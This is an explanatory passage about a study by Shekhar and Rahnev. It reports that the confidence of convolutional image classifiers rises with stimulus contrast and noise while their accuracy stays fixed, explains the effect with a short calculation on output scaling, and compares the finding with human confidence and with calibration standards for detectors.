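Shekhar and Rahnev gave these two tasks and a new one to three kinds of convolutional network, including VGG-19 and ResNet-50. They trained 25 copies of each and chose the pictures so that average accuracy was about 70% at every energy level. Confidence rose with energy in all three tasks for every kind of network. In most cases it averaged above 0.9, far higher than the accuracy. Confidence still rose with energy after they adjusted the temperature to correct the general overconfidence.

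Two common psychological explanations for the effect are that people ignore evidence against their choice when judging their confidence, and that they underestimate the noise in their own judgement. The networks had neither mechanism built in, so neither is necessary for the effect. Shekhar and Rahnev traced it to the networks' final outputs, where higher energy moved the outputs for the two possible answers further apart and made them more variable.

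A simple calculation shows why this raises confidence. Suppose the network chooses between two answers by the sign of its output, which is normally distributed with mean +m for one answer, −m for the other, and standard deviation s. Its accuracy is then Φ(m/s). With m = 0.52 and s = 1, this is 70%, and doubling both leaves it at 70%. But an output of 1 becomes 2, which raises its sigmoid confidence from 0.73 to 0.88. Lowering the temperature has the same effect, as does brightening the input of a network without biases.

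The new task is the closest of the three to a global change of contrast, because it raises the contrast and the noise of a single striped patch together. But Shekhar and Rahnev tested it only on networks, so it provides no evidence about people. In a different task, judging whether a set of patches is redder or bluer on average, higher energy lowered people's confidence but raised the networks'. The similarity between people and networks is therefore limited to certain kinds of picture. The tasks also all had two known answers, so none tested whether people find an object unfamiliar.

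The studies suggest that human confidence depends on more than the quality of the evidence, but they don't show that a machine should copy people in this respect. If two sets of pictures lead to the same accuracy, well-calibrated confidence should be the same on average for both, and neither people nor networks meet that standard. It is reasonable to hold a detector to a higher standard than human vision here, provided its confidence also drops when dim light makes its answers less accurate.
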